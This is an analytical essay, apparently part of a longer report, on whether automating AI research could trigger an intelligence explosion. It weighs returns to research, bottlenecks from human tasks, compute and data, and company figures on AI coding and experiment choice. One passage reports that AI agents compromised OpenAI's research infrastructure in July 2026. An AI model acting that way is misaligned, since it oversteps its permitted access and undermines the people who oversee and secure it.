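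Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method for language models, based on OpenAI's spending and staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, they estimate that research inputs overall grew at about 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an *r* of 0.96. Counting staff as the only input would raise *r* to 1.3, moving the estimate across the threshold.

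### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before (1 ÷ 1.31).

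They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after log₂ 10 ÷ 0.39 = 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The time for nine doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Within another two months, the equation reaches infinity. The equation leaves out the time needed to produce each generation of the system, so its ninth doubling lasts only about 16 days, far less than a long training run.

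The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work alone should keep the increase to a factor of two or less. Ho and Whitfill also call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say their data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope the ratio is more reliable.

However, the projection depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If *r* stays at 1.39 and λ is set to 1, the usual upper limit, β becomes 0.72 and the difference shrinks to 0.28. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months.

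λ might also be well below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites evidence from the economists Jones and Williams that it is above 0.5 in ordinary research. It also argues that λ would be closer to 1 for AI. When a field expands, it may have to recruit less able people, but another copy of an AI is as good as the first. Copies of one model may also be more likely to have the same ideas, though, which would lower λ.

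The next table applies the same calculation to other values, still with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It shows how many months pass before progress is ten times as fast.

| Returns to research (*r*) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 181 | 91 | 66 |
| 1.2 | 72 | 37 | 27 |
| 1.39 | 44 | 23 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 27 | 14 | 11 |
| 3.2 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

With λ at 1, the 90% interval for language models alone gives times from 11 months to more than seven years. For the other two fields, the interval extends below 1, where the speed-up never happens. All the times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. Tadepalli's combined rate of efficiency growth implies a doubling about every nine months, which would double every time in the table.

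The slower cases also require *r* to keep its value over far more progress. With λ at 1 and *r* at 1.39, software has to become nearly 4,000 times as efficient before the pace of progress rises tenfold. With *r* at 1.2, it has to become a million times as efficient, and with *r* at 1.07, about 10¹⁵ times. That last figure exceeds Forethought's rough estimate that software could become 10¹² times as efficient, so an *r* barely above 1 might never produce a tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

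If *r* were slightly below 1, growth would not look much like a fizzle either. With *r* at 0.95 and λ at 1, the growth rate takes 19 doublings to fall by half. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling time, software would improve about 500,000-fold in ten years, even though the model classifies this growth as fading. This widens Yudkowsky's "keyhole" for a gradual takeoff, because growth can look roughly exponential for a decade without *r* having the exact value needed to keep it exponential forever.

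The 17-month estimate may also be too long, because it starts at today's pace, while full automation would greatly expand the workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That is enough for around 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million at the low end of their range. If a company went from 5,000 researchers to 2 million, its labour would rise 400-fold, and even with λ at 0.5, progress would immediately be 20 times as fast, before any feedback.

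Such a jump is a good reason to distrust both the projection and the equation. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, without waiting for any experiments to finish.

### What the estimates may be missing

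Computing power grew enormously during the years these studies cover, which probably makes *r* look higher than it is. Some algorithms help much more at a large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computation and fairly small ones when it uses little. As researchers got more chips, they could keep finding ideas that nobody had been able to try before. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would stop growing.

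Two estimates suggest that the effect could be large. In an online comment, Davidson noted that Epoch AI estimates that efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, doubles every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it measured efficiency at a fixed level of capability, which reduces the influence of growing hardware. Adjusting a vision estimate of 1.26 by the same ratio would lower it to about 0.7.

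Tadepalli reports a more extreme result from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves about 2.6-fold from everything else. Counting only that 2.6-fold gain would put *r* near 0.1.

That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. A developer whose supply of chips stopped growing would still have an enormous number of them, and could keep looking for algorithms that work well at that scale. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, or turn to approaches that need less computing power. Ho and Whitfill would like to test this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.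 If experiments limited progress even moderately, Ho and Whitfill would cut each of their own estimates to a third of its value, which would put them all below 1.

Counts of papers and authors are also poor measures of research labour. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the people who developed that idea, but counting all AI papers includes many who contributed nothing to language models. The estimate based on OpenAI also omits relevant labour, because the company draws on academic research.

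Correcting for this would probably raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing power have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, adding universities would lower the growth of inputs without changing the growth of outputs. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. Using that figure instead of staff growth at the frontier companies would raise the estimate from 1.07 to more than 4. But outside ideas may contribute little to frontier models if nobody has tested them at that scale, and then the narrower count would be more accurate.

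Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better post-training and scaffolds. This makes the estimates of *r* too low, especially in the calculation for OpenAI, which counts the staff and chips that produce those improvements as inputs. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have marked an acceleration that a constant average rate hides. But such gains might not continue at the same pace under full automation, especially those from scaffolds, which tend to level off.

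### More researchers or better ones

The derivation assumed that doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers. That follows if *A* measures inference efficiency, which is how efficiently a finished model runs. Ho and Whitfill, like most others, measured training efficiency, which lets a developer build a better model with the same chips but doesn't directly let the developer run more copies of it. Using such figures in the equation requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency.

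Tadepalli's data are somewhat reassuring. The cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level fell about 2.7-fold a year. These rates are close, but the first is based on a small set of openly available models over less than two years, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Even if the rates are similar, the two kinds of efficiency may respond differently to extra research.

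Even a perfect measure of inference efficiency would only track how many AI researchers can be run, not how able each one is. Ord calls growth in numbers alone an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill make the similar point that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably change little.

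If a more intelligent researcher is worth more than any number of weaker ones, improving AI's intelligence adds more to research than the equation accounts for, and the true *r* could be much higher. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, because developers can always choose to make AI more efficient and will presumably also work on its intelligence when that would help research more.

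But greater intelligence may also be harder to produce. Ho and Whitfill note that research output has plausibly grown much more slowly if it is measured as intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower *r*. They have little data on how much greater intelligence helps research or how hard it is to produce. For example, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one twice as intelligent would replace.

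## How much of the work the loop covers

The calculations with *r* assumed that AI does all the research, but at present people still do part of it. Coverage is the share of the work of improving AI that AI itself does and whose results are carried into the next system. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

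In AI research, better models can raise both coverage and productivity. Tadepalli separates these effects by distinguishing more capable AI, which can do more kinds of research task, from more efficient AI, which uses the same chips to do more of the tasks it can already do. Most estimates of *r* measure efficiency and give little information about coverage.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days' work instantaneous. The other ten days of work still go at the old pace. The project now takes ten days, so it goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement to AI's part can make it any faster. Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

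speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*a*)

Here *s* is the share of the original time that AI covers, and *a* is how many times faster AI does that share.

| Share covered | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the loop covers half of the work, the pace at most doubles. Going from 90% to 95% coverage raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 20 times, and going from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again. If coverage rises steadily, most of the speed-up therefore comes near the end.

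AI can also help without being fast. If it does its 90 days of work at a person's speed, each project still takes 100 days, but the researcher is needed for only ten of them and could run ten projects at once. The company then gets ten times as many results, which may raise the gain per turn of the loop but does not shorten the generation time.

These examples assume that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, a team can often do more of whatever work has become easier, for instance by running twenty experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. As σ rises towards 1, extra work of one kind can more easily make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1 or above, unlimited output on a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

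Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

| σ | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

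The formula leaves the remaining tasks with the same people and equipment as before. If people did all the work at first, and those whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, the gain is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). With 90% automated and σ at 0.3, the gain rises from 2.7 to 27. With σ at 0, it is the tenfold speed-up of the first example. A company would therefore gain far more from automated programming if its programmers could become good research directors.

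### Why one model needs 13% and another needs nearly everything

Jones and Tonetti model the whole American economy with σ set at 0.3. They call its tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and making all its tasks infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise it by about 18%.

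Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, which leads to more automation. When they calibrate it to American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume to be 0.5% a year.

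The historical figures behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points. But the formula for the gain does not depend on this history.

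*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which much less automation is enough to produce explosive growth. The model connects several research sectors, so that better software helps hardware researchers, better hardware helps software researchers, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

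*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the threshold for explosive growth is only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware.

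The gap between the two models comes mainly from σ, which Davidson and his co-authors set at 1. Suppose that AI does 20% of the work in a sector and the number of AI workers keeps doubling. With σ at 1, each doubling raises output by 15%, and ten doublings quadruple it. With σ at 0.5, the first doubling adds 11%, the second 6% and the third 3%, and the total gain cannot exceed 25%. The extra output can keep paying for more AI workers who produce still more output if σ is 1, but that loop soon fades if σ is 0.5.

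Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out such bottlenecks, which they think matter. They argue that AI can keep taking over new tasks quickly enough to make up for the drag. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation behaves in much the same way, so the two groups disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. They disagree about how fast the human share shrinks and whether it ever reaches zero. In the formula with σ at 0.5, output can double every year if the human share halves every year, but the total gain is limited to 20-fold if the share gets stuck at 5%.

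Neither model includes a measured value of σ for the tasks within AI research, and it probably varies from problem to problem. When a score shows which version of a program is fastest, an agent can replace judgement with thousands of attempts. That works badly when each attempt is expensive or there is no agreed way to score the results. Charles Jones gives an example of this difficulty from mathematics in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

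Coverage can vary across the parts of an AI system as well as across tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, perfecting the first makes the system at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while, which they call a "growth spurt", and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures.

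### From writing code to building the next model

AI companies have published a good deal in 2026 about how much of their work AI does. The figures cover five kinds of work very unequally: writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments to run, judging what the results are worth, and putting the successful ideas into the next model.

Coverage is highest for code. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good.

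AI also does much of the work of running experiments. The median agent user among OpenAI's researchers used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. OpenAI reports that agents increasingly monitor training runs and solve technical problems. One team has stopped holding sessions where it helped researchers fix broken experiments. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

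Over the previous six months, when OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they still needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model, up 50 percentage points in six months. The companies' safety reports, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems.

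The newest evidence has most changed what we know about AI's ability to choose experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design experiments one after another, while a separate agent writes all the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the result. The score is based on how much experimental computation the model saves compared with an expert. A model that does as well as the expert with half the computation has twice the expert's "experimental taste". The test has eight open-ended tasks, and the standard for each is the best attempt by at least two human experts, with 24 experts in all.

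By this measure, the efficiency of frontier models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every three months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). Because a researcher with twice the taste needs half the computation, better taste lets a company do more with its chips as well as its people.

An earlier comparison at Anthropic provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when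 people chose badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, which do not show that Claude usually chooses better.

*TasteVal* supplies the problem. The ability to decide which problems deserve attention is harder to measure, partly because experts disagree. Anthropic has a separate benchmark for this, TASTE, made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers would agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in its original tests scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

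OpenAI's records also suggest that AI has moved little into this part of the work. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text its agents produce. That share may understate the agents' influence on planning, since a decision to abandon a project can take only one sentence, far less text than the project's code. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

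People also control the last step. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it allowed work on its new Astra model only under tighter security. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Research continued, but it became harder to get improvements into the company's most capable system, a change that a high share of automated code would not show.

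### From a share of the work to a speed

Anthropic's two figures for code show how little we can learn from the share of work an AI does. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Claude's true share is somewhat above 80%, so the remainder is smaller, but we can't tell from these figures whether Claude replaced much of the old work or mostly added to it.

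Some of the added work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic describes the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so they did not save the company four years of work.

The work around the code also limits how much AI can speed up research. If, for example, researchers spent 40% of their time writing code, 25% running experiments and 35% choosing, judging and integrating (these numbers are invented), making the coding ten times as fast and the experiments three times as fast would make the whole job only 2.1 times as fast, even if AI wrote every line. Coding would then take up 8% of the new total time, and the tasks that AI had not sped up would take up 74%. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck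 if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. AI can also review code, and Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Measuring productivity directly avoids some of these problems. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI reduced their productivity, though that result is now mainly of historical interest. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was about four times, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway, but it still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The surveys record what people believe rather than an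 effect measured by experiment, so comparing them with the trial does not give a clean measure of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether such gains are large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

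The return to research is again *r*, but the inputs now include computing power as well as labour. When AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubled the number of AI researchers, so the other two quantities multiplied to 1 and only *r* mattered. When AI does only part of the research, doubling its efficiency may increase research effort by much less.

One analysis estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, which makes the return on research inputs 1. Progress then accelerates only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort. The same analysis finds that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate, each point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point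 more than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI has since made them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. With the survey's 1.4- to 2-fold gains, the figure is 2% to 4% per point. Research effort would also have risen by less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs.

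Small changes to the estimates can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so inputs may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

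The 9% per point is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the value of a point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. Still, it gives a company something specific to measure with each new model, namely how much more research the company gets done than with the last one.

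### Lambert's lossy loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, forecasts near-linear progress because of three kinds of friction. He expects engineering and basic model research to become automated, but he has doubts about what comes after that.

One limit is that agents improve things too narrowly. An agent can reduce a model's error on a test without necessarily making the model more useful to people. The best researchers balance many measures at once and make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which tried to automate model design, and says it never changed his job.

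Another friction is that agents are hard to use in large numbers. A researcher gets a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Having AI manage the agents may not help much, because agents built on similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert refers to Amdahl's law and expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time experiments take. The last and smallest friction is political, because people inside a company will keep arguing over who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips.

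Anthropic considers a similar objection to its own evidence and replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas like the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. If that is right, the tasks humans still do matter less to progress than Lambert believes. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, its evidence implies "compounding acceleration".

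If people must always do 5% of the work, in fixed proportion to the rest, automation can make progress at most 20 times as fast. Twenty years of progress in a year would be an enormous change, but the pace would not keep rising unless the loop covered a growing share of the work or plentiful AI work were a good substitute for scarce human judgement.

A better reply to Lambert is that the loop may come to cover more of the work, because AI is improving quickly at tasks he expected to stay human for longer. Choosing experiments is a large part of a top researcher's intuition, and frontier models have recently doubled their efficiency at it about every three months on *TasteVal*'s tasks. Friction also doesn't make growth linear by itself. In Burtsev's model, a company can lose half of every gain on the way to the next system and still have a self-amplifying advantage, as long as the other half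 outweighs the rising difficulty of research. Lambert's conclusion requires losses that leave too little to outweigh that difficulty, or that grow as the loop speeds up. He gives a reason to expect growing losses, which is that more agents bring more repetition, but he doesn't measure how fast the losses grow.

His case is more convincing for choosing problems than for choosing experiments. He doubts that agents that are good at making progress towards a known goal will find the next paradigm, such as models that keep learning while people use them. The tasks in *TasteVal* do not test that ability, and the results on TASTE give little reason to think models have it yet. Better models would not automatically remove the political friction either, because a company's leaders would have to choose to let an AI system decide which projects get the chips.

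## Limits from experiments, data and work that must be done in order

Even if AI took over the remaining human tasks, including choosing research problems and deciding who gets the chips, it would still have to test its ideas with limited computing power, find data to learn from, and wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. Better software doesn't automatically remove any of these limits, and the projections based on *r* mostly left them out.

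### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, rather than for running AI researchers or training the final model. The better extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, the less a shortage of research compute would slow an automated laboratory.

A laboratory with ten researchers and ten chips can run ten experiments a day if each experiment occupies one researcher and one chip for a day. With 1,000 researchers and the same ten chips, it would still run ten, and 990 people would have nothing to do. But if a researcher without a chip could learn half as much by analysing old results as by running an experiment, the 1,000 researchers would together learn about 50 times as much per day as the original ten.

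The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to labour and research compute instead of to different tasks. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company will increase its computing power per researcher by roughly σ%. σ is 0 in the first laboratory and very high in the second. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows but research compute does not, assuming that the two inputs matter equally at the start.

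| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | 71 | About 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

Any value below 1 eventually makes research compute the bottleneck, but a value slightly below 1 allows a very large gain first.

### Opposite results from the same four companies

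Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and how the companies responded gives some indication of how easily one input replaces the other.

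The first specification uses the raw quantity of research compute. As computing power got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of research spending fell. Companies behave this way when they can replace one input with the other, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second specification counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. If those models become ten times as large, each experiment needs ten times as much computing power. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Labour's share of spending still fell, which suggests that companies could not replace experiments with more researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, although the model does not allow negative values.

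The two results have very different consequences once AI does all the research labour. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as in the simpler equation. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so *r* must exceed 3 if that weight is one-third. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

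They do not decide between the specifications. The first has better data, but there is a statistical argument for the second. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

However, the second result depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, the only figure available. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the second specification fits the data almost perfectly.

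The first result is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one puts σ below the threshold. An explosion might still be possible for a while at 0.89, since the maximum gain in research effort at that value is about 270-fold in the table.

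Newer work has not settled the question. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83), but this estimate comes from an earlier model of automation and describes substitution between research tasks. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his finding that σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty is weak evidence on whether experiments would be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption with data.

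### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

With a fixed supply of chips, the largest training runs stop using more physical computing power. A company could keep running as many large experiments as before, but millions of AI researchers would have to share them. If extra researchers can barely substitute for computing power (σ close to 0), most of them would add nothing.

Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that they also make the final training run more efficient by the same proportion. If the company uses this gain to train a more capable model, an experiment at the new frontier needs as much compute as one at the old frontier did.

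But a company could hold its models' capability constant for a while and use better algorithms only to reduce the compute they need. Doubling efficiency would then double both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers it could run. Because both inputs would grow at the same rate, neither would limit the other, σ would stop mattering, and progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1. At first, the company would get more AI researchers of the same ability. This approach also requires the compute per experiment to fall as fast as the compute per AI researcher. That may not happen, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly involve running them.

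Another way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a company that can predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments could keep rising on the same chips.

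There is good evidence that some of the most valuable ideas are hard to assess at small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Removing a single innovation from a small model usually changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even after including other innovations from published work, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

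Much of the rest appears to come from methods that work better as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, with up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88% of the doublings in that gain. The total is about half the figure that Tadepalli cites from their work, but the small remainder from all other changes is the same in both. The largest models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger than any in the experiments, so the extrapolation is very long.

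Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is lower. With 100 units of training compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it further, to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more chips, so automated researchers could discover much better algorithms that nobody can yet use.

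Their more optimistic explanation is that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because companies were scaling up. The history of a period of growing computing power can't show how many methods suited to a fixed supply of chips remain to be found.

The same history gives mixed evidence on whether small experiments predict results at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and could tell that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A single small experiment would have shown only a modest gain. However, in 2020 Jared Kaplan and other researchers recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had used small models to work out how to balance model size and data. Their recipe and the 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's group tested but diverge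 at larger ones.

Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible. That seems fair if one also accounts for the loss of efficiency from errors, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. An error that large would waste a lot of computing power but would not stop progress. An automated laboratory could reduce the risk by occasionally checking its predictions at larger scales. It would therefore need some large experiments, though perhaps far fewer than Whitfill and Wu's second specification implies.

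Choosing experiments well also saves computing power. On *TasteVal*'s tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled, so their estimates do not capture the substitution of better judgement for computation. A laboratory might be able to replace many experiments with better judgement even if it could not replace them by adding a thousand researchers of average skill.

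### Data and feedback from outside

AI research also needs data, and past progress has relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Human demonstrations may also become less useful, because people will struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI does better than they do.

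In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants in five interviews saw the quality or quantity of data as a binding constraint on building AI that could contribute meaningfully to research.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way around the shortage of training data. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from the result. The model thus generates its own training data, and as it improves, it can learn from harder problems. AI research partly fits this pattern, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster.

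But a new training method may take a whole training run to test. Producing each result used to train an AI system to do better research therefore takes research compute, so the shortage of data is partly a shortage of chips. Two of the interviewed researchers thought AI would find it fairly easy to come up with ideas but difficult to tell good ones from bad. Another said most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. If so, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers could produce far more proposals than it had the compute to test.

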